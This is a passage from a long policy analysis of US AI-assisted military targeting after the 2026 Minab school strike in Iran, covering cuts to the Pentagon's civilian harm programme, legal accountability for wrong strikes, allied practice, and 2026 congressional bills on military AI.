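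Central Command had said it needed at least nine people to function. A rough calculation shows what having only one meant in the war with Iran, when US forces hit about 340 targets a day. Suppose a second look at a target takes half an hour and each person works ten hours a day. Sixteen people could check 320 targets a day, nearly all of them. One person could check 20, or about 6 per cent. (The half hour is invented, and a real team would also have to assess harm from earlier strikes.)

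The shortage also seems to have affected work after the strikes. In May, a senator asked Admiral Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran. Cooper said it had not, although Just Security says department policy required it to. Five days later, he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend on the reports and that only the Minab school matched a US strike. He may have been right, since Israel was also bombing Iran. But before 2025 the department had set up special cells for this work so that it would not depend on ad hoc reviews.

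The Center's AI assistant greatly shortened one checking task in an exercise, so one could argue that AI can do some of the work lost to the cuts. But the department has not published evidence that the assistant can replace a red team or investigate an allegation.

### Why the leadership cut the programme

Shortly after taking office in 2025, Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between three options: cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or ending the programme. Officials told ProPublica that he expected the commanders to share his view that the focus on civilians was "woke" and got in the way of "maximum lethality". None chose to end the programme. Nine picked the staff cut, which preserved the most of it. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme.

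Central Command pressed to keep all 16 of its civilian harm staff. In a memo reported by Defense One, it warned that losing them would make US strikes less efficient because of "an increased risk of target misidentification". This is an argument about military effectiveness, since a bomb that hits the wrong building also misses the enemy. Hegseth seems to think that protections for civilians slow commanders down and make them hesitate. That can happen, and a missile launcher may escape if a red team holds up the strike for an hour. The commanders who ran such operations knew about that risk and still wanted the staff.

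The Army gave a more practical reason, that the programme was redundant. US forces already had lawyers, no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates. But a collateral damage estimate starts from an identification that somebody else has made, and red teams were there to question that identification. The Joint Staff told Hegseth's office that it disagreed with the Army.

In April 2026, after the strike on the Minab school, Colby sent Hegseth a new proposal for a programme of 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the original number and almost exactly the size that nine commanders had chosen a year earlier. Several officials told ProPublica that the commanders supported the proposal. All the regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, where it could work more easily with the Navy and Air Force. Colby wrote in his memo that the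 programme would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Those tasks come after a strike, so the effect on targeting would depend on how many of the 70 worked on maps and red teams.

ProPublica reported in August that the Pentagon might soon adopt the plan. No decision appears to have become public since. Colby had also told the inspector general that a review of the Center would finish by January 2026 and a review of the related policy by the end of the year. Just Security could not establish whether either review was complete.

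### Whether the programme saved lives

The inspector general checked whether safeguards existed and had staff, but did not measure how many lives they saved. An earlier audit, from 2021, was similarly limited. It found that Central Command followed US doctrine and its own procedures when choosing and striking targets, which supports the military's case. But the command kept such inconsistent records of civilian casualties that it could not prove its units had followed the policy on civilian harm.

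The department could have measured the programme's effects but declined to set goals for doing so. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. According to the inspector general's summary, the GAO recommended that the department set performance goals and measures for the plan's effects, and the department disagreed.

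The remaining evidence is mostly the opinion of people who worked with the programme. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials told ProPublica the programme's policies would "almost certainly" have reduced the number of civilians harmed in the year to March 2026. Some of them may have been defending their own work. Central Command's memo deserves more weight, because the command's leaders had used the programme's staff in real operations and were telling a new defence secretary something he did not want to hear. According to the memo, the programme had improved the command's precision, but the published extracts give no figures and do not identify a strike that the staff stopped.

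Better evidence would not have been hard to collect. Suppose red teams had questioned 50 of 1,000 proposed targets, and new images had shown civilians living at 20 of the 50. If commanders had then dropped those 20, the programme could have counted 20 mistaken attacks it helped prevent. The Army's complaint about redundancy would look stronger if commanders had already planned to drop those 20, or if the new images had confirmed that all 50 were military.

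Supporters reply that the programme never had time to prove itself. The Center planned to reach full strength by September 2025, but the cuts began about seven months earlier. It first ran a course to certify people for the harm assessment cells in June 2025, when the department was already shrinking the programme. The short time is a good reason not to treat the lack of results as evidence of failure, but it is a weaker excuse for the lack of measurement. Two and a half years had passed since the plan's release, and staff could have started recording questioned targets on the day the first red team began work.

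The heavy death toll in Yemen in 2025 cannot settle the matter either, because the campaign, which began in March while the programme was losing staff, was also far more intense than the strikes before it. The Center helped Central Command's assessment cell judge which local organisations in Yemen were reliable sources. It also planned to send people to join the cell, but the campaign ended before they could go. The Center later interviewed people involved in the campaign for a study of its lessons. That study would be the most relevant evidence, but the department has classified it.

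### The Netherlands, Britain and the contact group

The Netherlands took up civilian harm policy after a Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015 and set off a nearby store of munitions. At least 70 civilians died and hundreds were wounded, according to Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026). The Dutch public did not learn until 2019 that its air force was responsible, and the news caused a national scandal and accusations of a cover-up.

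The Hawija strike exposed weaknesses in both damage estimation and reporting. The standard US method for estimating collateral damage, which Dutch staff also learn, leaves out secondary explosions, so it could not have predicted what made the strike so deadly. The coalition's policy of not attributing casualties to any one country made it easier to stay silent about the strike for four years. A better target detector would not have helped with either problem, because the factory was the intended target.

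The scandal was part of the background to closer Dutch work with the US. In 2023 the two countries founded the International Contact Group on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, in which governments compare their methods. Ten countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, took part in a meeting in September 2024, according to the Australian Civil-Military Centre's *Joint statement* (2024). In a report from the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights (2025), a British charity, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey drew lessons from Hawija for British policy.

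Britain's Ministry of Defence has since released a summary of an independent review of its own system. According to *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response* (2026), by the charity Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, the reviewers found that adequate systems to track, investigate and respond to civilian harm were missing, had fallen into disuse, or would not cope with a modern or larger war. They recommended new procedures for tracking and investigating harm, more use of public information such as social media, and reviving the means of compensating victims.

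These findings make it harder to rely on Britain's record of almost no civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. If the ministry starts to track harm properly, its official count may rise in the next war even if British strikes become safer.

The contact group has continued under British and Dutch leadership. It met at NATO headquarters in Brussels on 10 September 2026 without a US delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026). The group has no authority over its members' forces, so the US absence did not change any country's rules. But European armies are now buying the same kind of targeting software that US forces used in Iran, and the US officers who could have told them most about the mistakes at Minab did not attend.

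## Who answers for a wrong strike

US officials meet doubts about AI in targeting with an argument about responsibility. Admiral Cooper gave the start of it in March 2026, when he said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That assurance protects civilians only as part of a longer argument:

1. A person approves every strike.
2. That person can judge the target independently of the software.
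3. When a strike goes wrong, investigators can trace the error.
4. The people at fault answer for it.

### How far the record supports the argument

The public record mostly supports the claim that a person approves every strike. Decision-support software is not known to have ordered any US strike by itself, and even the Israeli officers who described Lavender said that a person approved each target.

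Independent judgement is harder to show, because reviewers can assess only the information they are given. At Minab, US missiles destroyed a school that a target database still listed as military. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a military lawyer who relied on that label would not have found the mistake. The lawyer would have asked whether a naval building is a lawful target, which it is.

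Tracing errors has also proved difficult. The military said it had "no way of knowing" whether computer vision had helped find the target of the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. By September 2026 the Pentagon had not released its Minab inquiry. Even a published inquiry may not settle what went wrong. The Navy reported on the USS Vincennes within months of the ship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, yet scholars still disagree about whether the crew trusted its computer too much or too little. Crootof writes that the system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it, while Kahn and colleagues write that the system was right and the crew rejected it.

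The US record of holding people accountable for wrong strikes is mixed. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the US paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Nobody had to work out what part AI had played in any of these cases.

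### How the law judges a commander

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, whatever the outcome. The rule goes back to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet army to pursue him. The pursuit never came. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real on the facts he had. (It convicted him of other crimes.)

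But ignorance does not always excuse a wrong strike. In the 2003 case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Similarly, under US policy, a commander's good-faith belief that a target is lawful must be reasonable, and a Just Security article argues that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful.

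AI complicates legal responsibility for a wrong strike because software now determines much of what a commander sees. At Minab, the target file was wrong, but an analyst's note in a separate tool and the school's website had the correct information. If the law expected commanders to know only what was in the file or on the screen, a military could improve its legal position by buying software that shows its officers less. But commanders could not comply with a law that expected them to know everything on the internet.

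The law takes a middle course by requiring feasible precautions. A commander can reasonably rely on a filter after seeing evidence that it passes on the information that matters. Officers who know from tests that a platform flags old entries are in a much stronger position than officers who only assume it does. Some Central Command staff reportedly assumed this about Maven, and whether that was reasonable depends largely on what their superiors and the supplier had told them.

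### Two readings of Minab

Just Security finds two probable breaches. The school was a civilian object, so attacking it violated the rule of distinction unless the attackers' mistake was reasonable. Failing to verify its current use was a separate breach of the duty of precaution. The site was fixed, its change in use was visible in commercial satellite images, and nothing prevented the US from checking.

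Just Security also raises the question of whether officers could have reconsidered the second and third launches. By its account, the head teacher moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile hit, and the second missile then hit that room. If officers had pictures of the first impact, the duty of constant care required them to use what the pictures showed, but nobody had a chance to reconsider if all three launches had been programmed in advance.

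The Pentagon has not published a legal defence, but the same rules could support one. The officers relied on a database run by the agency whose job is to describe foreign military sites. They had thousands of targets to prepare, and what is legally feasible depends on the time and staff available. No commander can personally redo every analyst's work. A slower opening attack could also have let Iran fire more missiles.

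This defence is strongest for the individual officer who received the file and weakest for the leaders who set the timetable. A military that chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day creates its own shortage of time per target, and the law is unclear on how far an attacker can rely on such a shortage. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one in 500 old entries for fixed buildings now describes a place with 50 civilians in it, and checking an entry takes ten minutes. Checking all 500 would take about 83 hours, or one long day for eight analysts, and could spare 50 people. A commander would need a strong military reason to refuse that delay, since the buildings cannot move.

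Senior officers reportedly ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Those warnings make it harder to argue in the officers' defence that they had no reason to check. But there is no report that the warnings identified the building as a school.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects. Even a grossly negligent mistake does not meet that test. The US has not joined the treaty, but its own war crimes law also requires intent for the relevant offences and excludes collateral damage.

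Charging a commander for the acts of subordinates would also be difficult. Under the statute, a military commander can be liable if they should have known of the violation. Just Security gives a stricter test, that the commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the statute applies that test to civilian superiors. The larger obstacle is that the subordinates must have committed a crime, and nobody involved in the Minab strike appears to have meant to hit a school.

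Just Security therefore describes dereliction of duty as the most realistic charge. Article 92 of the US military's criminal code requires proof that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent to harm civilians, but they would have to connect the neglect to a particular person.

| Who might answer | Possible fault | Route to accountability | Main obstacle |
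|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who kept the entry | Left it out of date | Dereliction charge, or discipline at work | Several offices shared the task, and the charge covers only people in uniform |
| Officers who saw the warnings | Did not re-verify | Dereliction charge | Proving who saw which warning |
| The commander | Approved the strike or its timetable | Dereliction charge, or loss of command | Reliance on staff may have been reasonable |
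| The software supplier | Let users misunderstand what the platform checks | Lawsuit or contract penalty | Legal protection for military contractors |
| The United States | Failed to take feasible precautions | State responsibility under international law | No guarantee that victims receive anything |

### Disputes about the cause

The Pentagon assumes in its policy that existing law is enough. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Liang adds that the order implied a review of the department's earlier restraints.

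Crootof agrees with the Pentagon that AI should not be blamed, but she faults the department's targeting process. She traces the deaths in Kunduz and Kabul to confirmation bias. She thinks the US military already knows how to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment to do so.

The best reply is that software is part of the process, because it affects how many targets staff consider, which facts they see first and whether they think somebody else has checked. Two equally conscientious units could get different results if only one unit's screen shows the age of each label. Crootof accepts much of this and wants better system design, so the disagreement is over priorities. A government that treats Minab as a software fault will buy better software but may still leave only one person on the checking team.

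Crootof disagrees with the Pentagon that existing law is enough. She argues that the high bar for war crimes is appropriate but leaves a gap for accidents, because neither international nor US law gives their victims a remedy. She proposes a system to compensate civilians even when nobody committed a crime. If Just Security is right about precautions, Minab was legally more than an accident and the US as a state owes reparation, though Crootof notes that individual victims may still receive nothing.

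Critics including Jessica Dorsey, the legal scholar who drew lessons for Britain from the Hawija strike, fear that commanders will give most weight to whatever software can count. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but proportionality also requires a commander to judge the military value of destroying it.

Suppose the screen shows an estimate of four deaths beside a limit of five. The commander should decide whether the target is worth four lives, but the display makes it easy to check only that four is less than five, which is tempting at 300 targets a day. The display may also leave out that one of the four is the only doctor in the district, or that the target will be useless to the enemy by tomorrow.

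Defenders of the tools can reply that a commander without an estimate still has to guess, and that people guess badly. Lawyers can challenge a written figure, and auditors can compare it with the result. US doctrine also forbids basing the decision on the estimate alone. This is a good reply if commanders sometimes refuse strikes that fall under the limit. The military could show that they do by publishing how often it happens. Dorsey's argument mainly concerns harm to bystanders. It applies less to Minab, where the target was falsely labeled and even a careful weighing of harm against advantage would have relied on that label.

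A third group of critics worries that responsibility gets divided among too many people. After a strike like Minab, an analyst could say the label was right when someone entered it. The database office could say it had too few staff. The supplier could say it only displays the customer's data, which is close to what Palantir did say. The targeting officer could say he trusted the database, and the commander could say she trusted the officer, and all of them might be telling the truth. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argues that AI makes it harder to assign responsibility when bad data, software errors and weak oversight combine.

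Militaries divided the work of targeting among many people long before AI, and they make commanders responsible partly to keep everyone from blaming someone else. Software could make responsibility easier to trace, since a platform, unlike a telephone call, can record who opened which file and when. Senator Adam Schiff's 2026 bill would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, which would give investigators a name. But this would be unfair if the commander had no time to examine the target and no way to find out that the database was wrong.

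### Rules for weapons and rules for software

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on AI and force, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when autonomous weapons use force. It also sets up a review for these weapons, which can find and attack targets with no further human action once activated. Maven leaves the decision to attack to a person, so the review largely does not apply to it.

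Much of the risk comes before a commander gives final approval, while staff are still developing the target. AI software can nominate targets, describe a person's daily movements or recommend a strike, so it may already have determined which buildings are on the list by the time the commander approves it. Other uses seem to add little risk, such as Just Security's example of an analyst who uses AI to sort satellite images and then checks the results.

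The safeguards in the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill, the annual law that sets defence policy, are broader. Just Security reports that section 1647 applies both to autonomous weapons and to military AI used in targeting. It would require commanders and operators to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". This requirement is demanding for a drone that picks its own targets, but Maven easily meets it because it does not fire anything and an officer can always decline its advice. The officers at Minab could have stopped the strike at any time before launch but did not know that they should.

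Section 1647 also requires commanders to understand the operational context and comply with the law. That requirement would be more useful in a case like Minab if the final text made clear that commanders must understand the age and source of the data. The House bill has the clearest wording on scope. Its section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend its directive to systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That description fits Maven, but the bill would leave most of the detail to the Pentagon. On 5 June, President Trump had already ordered the department to rewrite the same directive.

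### What contracts settle

Contracts determine what a supplier allows and who pays for defects, but the attacker keeps the duty to verify a target. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it could have used Claude to help staff study a building in Minab.

The phrase "any lawful use" settles even less, because it leaves every hard question to the law of war as the Pentagon's lawyers interpret it. If an officer uses a language model to summarise an outdated file, that use is lawful as far as the people present can tell.

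A company's usage limit also applies only to its own models. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon moved Maven to other companies' models. Crootof concludes that private companies are a structurally weak check because they want future contracts and normally have a strong incentive to praise their products. She thinks Anthropic's warning that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons is credible because it went against that incentive.

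Companies face little risk of being held liable in court. The government indemnifies military contractors against product liability, Crootof writes, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court also gave contractors a defence where the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers that only it knew about. The disclosure condition is useful for targeting software because a contract could similarly require the supplier to tell every user, on the screen, which checks the platform does not perform. If Maven had displayed "This label has not been compared with recent imagery", staff would have had less reason to think that the comparison had been made.

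### Remedies proposed in 2026

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous AI outputs, and audit records for the most consequential uses. Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kelly's provision in the defence bill would turn Directive 3000.09 into law, so a new defence secretary could not withdraw it alone.

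The Senate Armed Services Committee took most of its text from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Liang reports that covered systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would supply the missing evidence of mistakes that checking prevented.

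For decision-support software, a useful record would list the sources behind each target, their dates, the model version, what it recommended, who reviewed the recommendation and for how long. With such a record, investigators could have answered the question about al-Rawi in minutes. Just Security finds that most of the Senate bills concentrate on technical failures and seldom require records of civilian harm or over-reliance on the software. A repository with that focus might include a crashed server but omit the Minab strike, where the software may have worked as designed.

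The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that covered systems work under realistic conditions. The checks would then be somewhat independent of the supplier and the command that uses the software. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to Liang. Schiff's bill is stricter about what testing must cover, requiring a realistic civilian presence.

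Critics still think the phrase "appropriate" human judgement is too vague. González told Responsible Statecraft that leaving it undefined is a loophole that could make Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill meaningless. Klare answered that the bill's exceptions are strict and would require a credible explanation from senior officials, though he conceded that a determined department will find a way around Congress. The committee later adopted Slotkin's prohibitions without the waiver, but did not specify how many minutes or independent sources an officer needs.

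A pause after grave harm would fill a gap in the bills. If a strike killed many civilians, the command would suspend similar strikes until it knew whether the same fault affected other targets. Airlines sometimes ground an aircraft type after a crash for the same reason. After Minab, the command could have stopped attacks on fixed buildings with old database entries while analysts rechecked the entries, and kept striking launchers it could see. Switching off Maven would make less sense, because staff would also lose the information it provides about civilians.

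A pause gives the enemy time to move weapons or repair air defences. The trigger is also difficult to choose, because requiring confirmed harm gives a command a reason to confirm slowly, while accepting any allegation lets the enemy stop a campaign with a false one. A short pause, limited to one type of target and triggered when the military's own staff believe a serious mistake is likely, would reduce both problems. Some Pentagon staff reportedly reached that view within hours of the Minab strike.

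Concerns about speed apply to most of these remedies, but mainly when targets appear suddenly. Protecting civilians also does not necessarily make missions less successful. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. Secrecy is a good reason to keep strike records from the public, but inspectors and members of Congress with security clearances could still read them.

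Keeping records would take little staff time. Spending five extra minutes documenting each of the roughly 13,500 strikes in Iran would have taken about 1,125 hours, or three people working ten-hour days throughout the 38-day campaign. The platform could fill in much of the form automatically. Independent testing and restoring the checking staff would take far more resources.

### The defence bill in December 2026

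The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing it with the Senate committee's text (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

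By 4 December House and Senate leaders had agreed to add limits on chip exports to China to the compromise bill, which they expected to release within days, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). They had not yet published the text, so it was unclear which of the AI safeguards would survive and whether those would cover decision-support software. Just Security found no Senate proposal that limited the pace of AI-assisted strikes or required a review when AI had contributed to civilian deaths.
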